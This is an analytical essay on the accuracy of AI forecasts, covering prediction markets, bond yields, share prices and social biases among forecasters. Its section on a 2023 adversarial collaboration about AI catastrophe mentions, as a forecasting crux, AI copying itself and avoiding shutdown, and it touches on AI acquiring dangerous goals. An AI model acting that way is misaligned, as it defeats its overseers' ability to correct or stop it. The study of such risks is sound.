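Kalshi's traders raised the price of the P versus NP contract within days of the Riemann proof, but their quick reaction doesn't show that they forecast accurately. There is little evidence on whether people with money at stake forecast AI better than others do. Most of the money is bet on other subjects, and the most popular AI contracts tend to be about which company will lead a ranking in a few weeks.

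### What traders bet on

An audit in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found that 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket might be useful to people who aren't betting. A few dozen of these tracked AI, and bettors traded about $25 million on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. *美國預測市場雙雄 Kalshi、Polymarket 爭霸* (方, 2026) puts total trading by June 2026 at about $33 billion on Kalshi and $14.5 billion on Polymarket. Bets on the top AI model were therefore around 0.05% of the total, though the periods don't match exactly.

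The audit compared each market's prices 7, 30 and 90 days before it settled with the outcome. Markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and have not improved since. The audit has no separate score for AI, and too few questions overlapped for a comparison with Manifold or Metaculus. Its author runs FutureSearch, which provides AI forecasters, so he has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of markets. He also describes himself as a long-standing optimist about them.

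Nobody appears to have published a study of Manifold's calibration on AI questions either, and individual markets, such as the one on the Olympiad, can't replace one.

The table shows the trading volume of some AI contracts. The figures come from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*; from Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* and Struct, which both republish Polymarket data; and from Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a copy of a Manifold page.

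| Contract | Amount traded |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June 2026 | $1.79 million |
| xAI has the top AI model on 31 August 2025 | $1.7 million |
| Google has the top AI model on 31 August 2025 | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5 by 31 August 2025 | $1 million |
| Anthropic's valuation when it goes public (all ranges) | $319,365 |
| Who proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | 282 mana (play money) |

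The contracts that drew a million dollars in bets covered the next few weeks or months. The long-dated Riemann market was so small that its price is almost no evidence of what informed people believed.

The popular contracts are also a poor measure of the pace of progress. In June 2026, traders gave Anthropic an 85% chance of having the best model at the end of the month. That price could have been the same whether every company was progressing very fast or not at all, because a ranking only compares companies with each other.

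### GPT-5 and the August 2025 ranking

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A few days earlier, Polymarket traders had given a 75% chance of a release by 10 August, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. That forecast has a very good Brier score of 0.06. But Sam Altman had been dropping hints, the press had reported leaks, and people suspected that large purchases from new accounts came from insiders. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) notes that an active market on the week of the release began to rise on 3 August. The traders were probably accurate because information had leaked, so the price was useful to anyone watching it but is not evidence that traders can forecast far ahead.

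Traders who expected GPT-5 to take the lead did badly. Six of the most prominent buyers of the contract for OpenAI to have the top model at the end of August had paid average prices between 16 and 52 cents. The price collapsed after the launch and ended at zero, as Google had the top model. Four of the six held almost no shares by the end, so they may have recovered some of their money, but the buyer who had paid 52 cents still held more than 1,300. Evans (2025) describes a backlash at the time. GPT-5 was a steady improvement, but its name and Altman's statements about it had led people to expect a big jump.

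The outcome also depended on the contract's rules. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner was the company with the highest score on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The contract used scores with "style control" off, without Arena's correction for features such as length and formatting, so a company could lead the corrected ranking and still lose. Ties went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet, which favoured Google over OpenAI. Someone who bought OpenAI at 52 cents could therefore have lost money even if they had judged GPT-5's quality correctly.

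A Kalshi contract that settles on 31 December 2026 offers a rare chance to compare traders with a panel on the same question. The contract pays out on the company that leads the coding section of LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions change regularly. In August, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported a price of nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, whose model was two points ahead. A panel of eight, described as experts, gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 37%. If Anthropic wins, the Brier score (lower is better) will be about 0.16 for the traders and 0.42 for the panel. If it loses, the scores will be about 0.36 and 0.12.

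The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win, which would make all nine contracts worthless. If the panel is right, fair prices for the nine should add up to about 90 cents, and anyone who treats those companies as the only possible winners will overestimate each one's chances.

Specialist knowledge may matter more than money on such questions. In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the finance researcher Richard Borghesi argues that prices are less informative about science when traders lack expertise. Some traders on AI contracts have excellent information, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is theirs.

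### Why long-dated prices are hard to read

Money in a contract is money that cannot earn interest elsewhere. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in nine years is worth about 70 cents today:

1 / 1.04⁹ ≈ 0.70

Suppose a trader is 80% sure that AI will reach some milestone, and the contract pays out in nine years. The most she should pay is

0.80 × 0.70 = 56 cents

Anyone who reads that price as a probability will think she puts the chance only slightly above 50%. The gap between the price and her actual probability is smaller if the contract pays as soon as the milestone is reached.

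The same trader values the opposite contract, which pays if the milestone does not arrive, at 14 cents (0.20 × 0.70). One contract of each type always pays a dollar in total, so buying "no" at 14 cents is equivalent to selling "yes" at 86 cents. If everyone shared her belief, nobody would buy "yes" above 56 cents or sell it below 86, and the price could stay anywhere in between.

For unlikely events, the effect pushes prices up. Someone certain that the milestone will not arrive would still pay only 70 cents for "no", and so has no reason to trade when "yes" is priced at 30 cents or less. A long-dated price of 10% may mean that traders consider the event possible, or only that the return from betting against it isn't worth the wait.

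Shorter contracts have a milder version of the problem. In June 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 16% chance that a quantum computer would be able to break Bitcoin's cryptography by the end of 2027. Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that such dates were probably too optimistic. At a 4% rate, the interest lost over the wait of about 19 months could keep the price of even an impossible event at around 6%, which might explain some of the gap between the market and Aaronson but not all of it.

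Interest on open positions removes much of this distortion. 方 reports that Kalshi pays about 3.25% to 4% a year on both cash and open positions. If a trader could get 4% elsewhere and Kalshi paid 3.25%, she would pay about 75 cents for the nine-year contract instead of 56. Polymarket pays 4% on positions in certain markets, but it can change the rate at any time. When the scheme began in September 2025, it covered political and geopolitical markets such as the 2028 presidential election, according to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* (2025). A long-dated AI contract may therefore earn no interest there.

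Interest also doesn't compensate the best traders, who can earn more elsewhere, so long-dated markets are least attractive to the people whose forecasts would improve them most. A trader who can earn 20% a year on short contracts would pay only about 32 cents for an 80% chance of a dollar in five years (0.80 / 1.2⁵). The same applies to play money on Manifold.

### The interest-rate argument

Government bonds trade in a huge market and pay interest, and some mature in 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that bond prices should reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

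People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. In the simplest version of the model, the rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth of consumption per person. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. Chow and colleagues use a benchmark with ρ = 1% and γ = 1. With 1% growth and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2%, fairly close to rates in rich countries. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. With 1% growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 12%.

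Using inflation-linked bonds and economists' forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that countries whose expected growth rose also tended to see higher real interest rates. In their original post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

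Because of the second possibility, low rates alone cannot show that people with short timelines are wrong, only that bond investors as a group were not acting on such timelines. In March 2026, the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) covered why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had still not appeared in interest rates.

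The argument is also much weaker when investors are unsure. Suppose they think that 30% growth might begin in 20 years. In the benchmark model, a 30-year bond would then have these real yields:

| Chance that explosive growth begins in 20 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

The yield responds so little because the bond is worth far more to people if explosive growth doesn't happen, so that scenario largely determines its price. A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.3 percentage points to the yield, which ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing could easily hide. Low rates are good evidence that investors did not consider explosive growth almost certain, but they are consistent with investors either dismissing it or giving it a 10% chance.

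### Objections to the argument

Uncertainty about growth can lower interest rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In the model, it lowers the rate by half of γ² times the variance of growth. With γ = 3, expecting one more percentage point of growth raises the rate by 3 points. But if the standard deviation of growth also rises from zero to 10 points, that lowers the rate by 4.5 points, for a net fall of 1.5 points. AI could plausibly increase both expected growth and uncertainty, so its net effect on rates depends on the size of each increase, which nobody knows.

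Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth from new products may affect interest rates differently from growth that supplies more of the same products. Someone who already has enough food and clothes might still save as much as before to pay for a treatment that cures ageing. Chow and colleagues accept that new products could break the link between growth and interest rates, but say that extinction risk would still raise rates. Critics doubt that people who fear extinction would borrow and spend, since they might prefer to prepare for the futures in which they survive.

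The economist Caleb Maresca drops the assumption that everyone shares the gains from AI. In his model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If most of the gains go to shareholders, everyone else may expect to become poorer and want safe savings. Low rates would then be compatible with investors expecting AI to transform the economy.

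### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested the simple argument more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The simple argument predicts that impressive releases would raise yields.

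Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus to separate good news from bad. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. If those releases had no effect, the chance of a fall that large within 15 trading days would be 0.7%, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. The changes around the second group were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

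In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be a strange response to faster AI progress, so they consider other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI growth will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but they cannot tell which is correct.

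The effect itself is uncertain. More than half of the release dates fell in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. The result remains statistically significant when any single date is removed, but not when certain pairs or trios are. Other events also moved bond prices during these periods. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

Björkegren repeated an earlier version of the test with 47 models, including 23 whose weights anyone could download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so the total effect was roughly zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The two samples differ, but a real response to news about AI should not depend so heavily on which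 models a researcher includes.

Björkegren points out another problem with the original estimates, which together imply that model releases in 2023 and 2024 alone lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. Under the simplest model, that could mean the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 3 percentage points over two years in which most forecasters moved their dates for human-level AI earlier. The bond studies suggest that investors may be paying attention to AI, but nobody can yet convert yields into a date.

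### Share prices and capability milestones

Investors have been far more enthusiastic about AI in the stock market. Anthropic was worth $1.8 trillion after its debut in November 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026). Early that month, Polymarket traders had put the chance of a value between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion at 65.5%, and the chance of the next range up at 18%. The result was so close to the $1.75 trillion boundary that a small difference in the share count could change which range was correct.

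Such a valuation is at most a forecast of profits, not of powerful AI, and even the revenue it implies depends on further assumptions. If investors want a return of 10% a year and expect the company to be worth six times its revenue in five years, a valuation of $1.8 trillion today implies about $480 billion in revenue by then. If they expect it to be worth twelve times its revenue, the figure is $240 billion. The AI Digest respondents greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, but their forecasts can be checked because they gave a specific number.

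Shares as a whole are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If profits grow as fast as the economy, the value of the market is

value = next year's profits / (r − g)

In the benchmark case, where γ is 1, the market is worth 100 times next year's profits whether growth is 1% with a 2% interest rate or 30% with a 31% rate. If γ is 2, so that the interest rate rises two points for each point of growth, the same increase in growth cuts the multiple from 50 to about 3. Expecting explosive growth could therefore leave share prices unchanged or make them crash, and fear of extinction would also lower them. A single company can still gain by taking business from others, but its share price then depends on competition as well as AI progress.

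Andrews and Farboodi found that share prices barely responded to new models. Around release dates, the S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, mostly moved as they would have on random dates.

AI shares then fell sharply in November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 5.5% on 5 November. According to Reuters, investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and the possibility that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The proof came about two weeks later, so anyone who had read the fall as a forecast of slower AI progress would have been badly wrong.

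Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, just after the stock market closed. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares hardly moved in after-hours trading. He thinks traders understood that the proof relied on a skilled mathematician and on software that checks mathematics, neither of which helps much with ordinary business. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who wrote that solving the hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". Marcus has long argued that investors overvalue AI, and after-hours trading tends to be thin, but his explanation is consistent with how shares are valued.

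If traders already give a milestone a probability p, the price includes that share of its effect, and the announcement adds only the rest:

change in price = (1 − p) × effect on the company's value

A 1% rise in a company's share price could mean that nobody expected the milestone and it was worth 1% of the company's value, or that traders were 90% sure of it and it was worth 10%. If the price does not move, the milestone may have been worthless to the company or fully expected. Metaculus's median date for the Riemann hypothesis was still 2035, so hardly anyone can have fully expected the proof, and its effect on profits was probably small. That conclusion depends on a separate forecast, because the probability traders gave the milestone cannot be worked out from the share price alone.

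Even a milestone with some commercial value would be hard to detect in a company's share price. According to Fortune, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the debut and were about 45% above it by 4 December. A milestone that moved the price by 1% or 2% would not stand out among changes of that size.

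## Selection, herding, hype and contrarianism as explanations

Share prices reveal little about what investors expected from AI, but written forecasts contain clear errors in both directions. Many people expected driverless taxis too early and mathematical proofs by AI too late. The usual explanations, each of which implies a pattern of errors, concern who the forecasters are, whom they copy and what they gain from a particular answer.

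| Cause | Predicted error | Where it should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Too early | Groups that people join because they expect AI soon |
| Herding | Either direction, with forecasts too close together | Groups that see each other's forecasts |
| Hype | Too early | People who profit from AI's reputation |
| Contrarianism | Too late | Public sceptics, and forecasters who assume little change |

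Some causes affect everyone. If the error is the forecast date minus the actual date, it has roughly three parts:

error = the group's lean + the surprise shared by all groups + the effect of the wording

When two groups answer the same question at the same time, the last two parts are about the same for both, so the gap between the groups mostly reflects a difference in lean. A group that leans towards early dates can still forecast too late a date if the shared surprise is large enough.

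### Selection

People who expect AI soon have more reason to read about it, join a forum such as LessWrong and volunteer for forecasting surveys. Forum members and survey volunteers therefore probably expect faster progress than other people do. If other people are about right, these groups will overestimate how fast AI will progress.

The AI Digest survey is a good test, because half of its respondents expected HLMI by 2030. They overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score and public concern, but underestimated the Cybench score and expected only about half of the actual revenue. They also underestimated how much AI could help people build weapons. According to Epoch AI, many argued, apparently correctly, that AI would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, but they did not expect it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which was also enough for the higher risk rating.

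*AI 2027* came from people who forecast unusually early dates for AI milestones, but its revenue forecast for this autumn was also too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd points out that Anthropic's was about $65 billion by then.

Selection better explains the differences between groups. In the collection of public predictions, people working on AGI gave dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. In the XPT, the experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an Effective Altruism meetup. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the experts expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. AI reached that level in 2025, so the experts were off by five years and the superforecasters by ten.

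The gap was even wider for research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, according to Todd. Metaculus users, who choose to forecast, expected the next prize problem to be solved in 2031. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Metaculus forecast came 11 months after the survey and also allowed for human solutions, so selection can't account for the whole 23-year gap.

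People who follow AI closely may also know more about it, which would produce the same gaps. Within the AI Digest sample, respondents with early and late HLMI dates were about equally accurate, so an early date was not a sign of better knowledge. Selection into the researcher surveys seems to have mattered little, at least for the traits the non-response checks covered.

### Cascades and visible medians

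Forecasters who see each other's answers may copy them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the theory. Watching others can pool information efficiently, but it can also lead a crowd to the wrong answer. In an information cascade, people ignore what they privately know and follow those before them, so the group stops learning.

Suppose people say in turn whether AI will pass a test next year. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. If the first two people say yes, the third should also say yes, even with a clue that points to no, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. A pair has a 1/9 chance of starting a wrong cascade and a 4/9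 chance of starting a right one, so the chance that the group ends up wrong is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%

This is true however many people follow. If 101 people answered separately, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

AI forecasters usually give probabilities, which give others more information than a yes or no. The third person in the example would say 89% if their clue pointed to yes and 67% if it pointed to no, so later people could work out which clue that person had. A complete cascade is therefore unlikely on a site like Metaculus, but milder copying is possible.

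Showing people an average seems to encourage copying. In an experiment reported in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, people in groups of 12 followed the group substantially more when they saw the average of other members' estimates than when they saw the individual estimates. Copying can also make a crowd look more certain than it should. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how estimates bunch more tightly after people see the common answer, even when that answer is far from the truth. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that some studies found large benefits from social influence, while others found herding and bias.

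### Do AI forecasts look like a herd?

One test compares the spread of forecasts with their error. According to *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009), independent forecasters with varied information should differ from each other about as much as they differ from the result. Financial forecasters' predictions often differ from each other much less than from the result, which herding might explain, as *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* notes.

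The AI forecasts with known spreads mostly don't show this pattern. In LessWrong's 2014 census, the middle half of the singularity dates spanned 90 years, from 2060 to 2150. If the forum's 2023 median of 2040 is right, the 2014 median was off by 50 years, well within the width of that spread. LEAP's experts also disagreed widely about the prize problems.

There is weak evidence of herding in forecasters' confidence. The Metaculus community was much overconfident in its numbers in Dillon's audit, while the AI Digest respondents' intervals for benchmarks were about the right width. Metaculus users can usually see a running median, which might explain the difference. But the two differed in questions and years, and Dillon examined a combined forecast, while AI Digest collected individual ones.

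Forecasts that suddenly move together are poor evidence of herding, because news can also cause this. People who answered the AI Digest survey after OpenAI announced o3 gave much higher FrontierMath forecasts than earlier respondents, but they could all have reacted to the announcement without copying each other. Shared news may also explain why forecast dates for human-level AI moved earlier together between 2020 and 2023. Stale forecasts are evidence of the opposite problem, since the forecasters did not react to news at all.

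### The debate about deference

Members of the Effective Altruism and AI safety communities have worried about a slower kind of herding, in which people defer to others, adopting their views out of trust without assessing the arguments themselves. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, an October 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that most people who quote dates have not studied the question, and that the community's knowledge may come from about ten people. Everyone would then mistake repeated opinions for independent ones and become too confident.

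Suppose a careful person's estimate typically misses by 15 years, in a random direction. Averaging 50 independent estimates cuts the typical error to about two years (15/√50). If the 50 people are repeating ten others, the error is nearly five years (15/√10), and if they are all repeating one person, it is still 15.

One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told them AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. These people were trusting smart acquaintances, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis. His prediction came true about a year later. The dozen opinions were closer to one independent opinion, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared, but deference did not necessarily make the forecast less accurate.

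Another commenter argued that people can defer to others without noticing. Someone who hears technical reasons for an early date may think they are judging the evidence, but the speaker has chosen which reasons to pass on.

*Deference on AI timelines* reports a survey of 91 forum users who named the people they deferred to most. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next. The survey's organisers thought that Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions, so someone who defers to all three has fewer than three independent opinions. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have named themselves because having an independent view sounds better. Trust was concentrated, at least in this group, but the survey did not measure whether people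 who deferred made worse forecasts.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* warns against giving one person's view special weight. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he still imagined that a few programmers with little computing power would make the decisive advance, but recent progress has used enormous amounts of computing power. The post calls these examples cherry-picked and concedes that a fuller list would make his record look better. Its author later said he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

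Yudkowsky's 2021 Olympiad forecast was better than Christiano's and the XPT panel's. Followers would have copied it, but they would also have copied his bad forecasts in 2001. *Deference Culture in EA* adds that when most people defer, few are left to notice what the community has missed.

Some forecasters try to avoid this problem. For example, a commenter on *Broad timelines*, another forum post, states probabilities close to their independent view so that others don't count the same opinion twice. Taking other people's views into account widens this commenter's range of dates and makes their median later. Herding should narrow the range, so deference had the opposite effect here.

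### Hype

Claiming that AI will soon do something remarkable can help founders attract investors, staff and customers, and help newsletter writers attract readers. If these incentives affect forecasts, the people with the most to gain should predict the earliest dates and make the largest errors.

The executives' dates for driverless cars fit this prediction, as do the failed claims by Musk and Amodei. Todd also found that company leaders were the main group to expect too much progress over the past 18 months, though only slightly. But honest optimism produces the same errors. The economists and machine-learning experts who forecast METR's first trial had no product to sell, and most could earn money for accuracy, yet they overestimated AI's benefit to programmers by nearly 60 percentage points. Ford ran a driverless venture until 2022, which suggests that the company's promise was more than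 publicity.

Comparing leaders' public forecasts with private ones, such as internal budgets, would separate hype from sincere error. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The closest evidence is AI Impacts' finding that public statements gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys, but the people who made the statements were not the people who answered the surveys.

The AI Digest respondents expected far too little revenue. If hype had misled the public, the people who follow AI news most closely should have expected too much. The launch of GPT-5 is a better example of hype misleading people, including the traders who had bet on OpenAI.

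Anyone who ignored forecasters with a commercial interest would also have missed some good forecasts. Hassabis was only about two months off on the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the recent progress in mathematics. Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Early dates probably attract readers, so it is plausible that newsletter writers make their forecasts earlier for that reason, but there is no data on whether they do. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland publicly moved their dates later, which would be an odd choice if they cared only about attention.

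### Contrarianism and caution

Sceptics can also gain attention by contradicting a popular view, and researchers who avoid predictions that sound like science fiction are less likely to look foolish. Superforecasters learn to start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and these usually favour little change. All three tendencies should produce dates that are too late.

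The public sceptics have a mixed record. Marcus and Brooks underestimated what AI could do at its best, but both forecast its reliability well. Reflexive doubt would not have helped them tell hard problems from easier ones. It is unknown whether attention affects their forecasts.

If researchers feared looking foolish, they should give later dates in public than in a survey that does not publish their names. AI Impacts found earlier dates in public statements, but selection could hide the effect of this fear, because people who expect AI soon may be more willing to speak publicly. The best evidence for a social cause is Christiano's admission that wanting to seem consistent had kept his Olympiad estimate too low, though this is only one person's memory of one forecast.

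The data support the base-rate explanation better, because it predicts the superforecasters' successes as well as their failures. In the XPT, caution made their forecasts less accurate on AI benchmarks but more accurate on climate technology. The same habit can therefore look wise or prejudiced, depending on how fast the field moves. Their caution is also not fixed, since by spring 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts did.

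Enthusiasts may also react against skeptics. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* called this "anti-deference" and suggested that if AI safety researchers don't respect Marcus, his doubts about deep learning may make them expect AGI even sooner. No study has measured this effect.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

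Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the XPT, and nine were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the recruiters expected each to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

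The sceptics began by reading arguments for AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 and would usually be known by 2030. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

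| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median odds of a catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times as high at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers had responded to AI risk, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out, so the debate itself changed forecasts even less than the table suggests.

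Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

Short-run forecasts explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

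The remaining disagreements were about how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some of that gap may come from the question's wording, as a commenter on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether it covered people who willingly rely on AI advisers. The groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

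These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The sceptics' starting point fits the base-rate explanation for why superforecasters predicted AI milestones too late. However, this project concerned catastrophe, and its main forecasts can't be scored for decades.

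The project also provides some evidence on herding. Two months of close contact did not make the groups copy each other, but both groups said they would change their forecasts considerably if their own peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted peer's change of mind would signal new evidence, but they could not rule out social pressure. A participant in the earlier XPT wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who considered recent AI advances "mostly hype", and he had come unprepared to argue with them.

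### Trends, new techniques and wording

Some errors need no social explanation. A few dozen AI Digest respondents gave reasons for their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found that some cited the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending the trend in scores. Other errors were careless, such as RE-Bench forecasts above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest possible score.

Extending trends can also explain why one person forecasts some subjects much better than others. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people in the AI safety community predicted AI's abilities well because they took steady trends on logarithmic graphs seriously. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to lead to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents. He was also right that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. But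 he wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks and AI to change people's political views. Selection would have pushed all these forecasts in the same direction. Nardo attributes the difference to politics and culture having no such graphs to extend.

Extrapolating trends can also lead to errors. Metaculus forecasters overestimated the number of AI papers partly because they expected exponential growth to continue. Many AI Digest respondents extended what they took to be the revenue trend, but revenue then grew much faster than that.

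Unforeseen techniques are a good explanation for the errors in mathematics, because nearly every group missed in the same direction. Examples include Minerva's jump on MATH and the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which used a route that forecasters could not have known about three months earlier. Forecasters cannot be expected to name such a technique in advance, but a good forecast leaves room for one. Technical surprise therefore explains a single miss better than a long series of misses on the same side.

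The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as the choice of forecasters. In 2023, asking AI researchers for years instead of probabilities made their forecast date for HLMI 17 years earlier, nearly the same as the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. Anyone comparing two groups' answers to differently worded questions could easily mistake the effect of the wording for bias.

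### A reversal around 2022

Luck is harder to rule out, because most of the recent questions come from a single period of fast progress. Fast progress makes any group that leans towards early dates look skilled and any cautious group look biased.

Older forecasts help to distinguish the effect of the period from the effect of who was forecasting. Dillon's 2021 audit showed that the Metaculus community had expected too many AI events to happen. In that period, executives were also missing their predicted dates for driverless cars. Since 2022, the large errors on mathematics and revenue have mostly been underestimates. Enthusiasts still had reasons to join AI communities and founders to promote their products, so selection and hype cannot easily explain why the errors changed direction.

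A faster pace of progress explains the change better. The comparison is imperfect because Dillon's questions also covered subjects such as publications and depended on whether anyone attempted a task. A better test would score the same people on similar questions in both a fast and a slow period. LEAP began in 2025 and has so far covered only a fast period.
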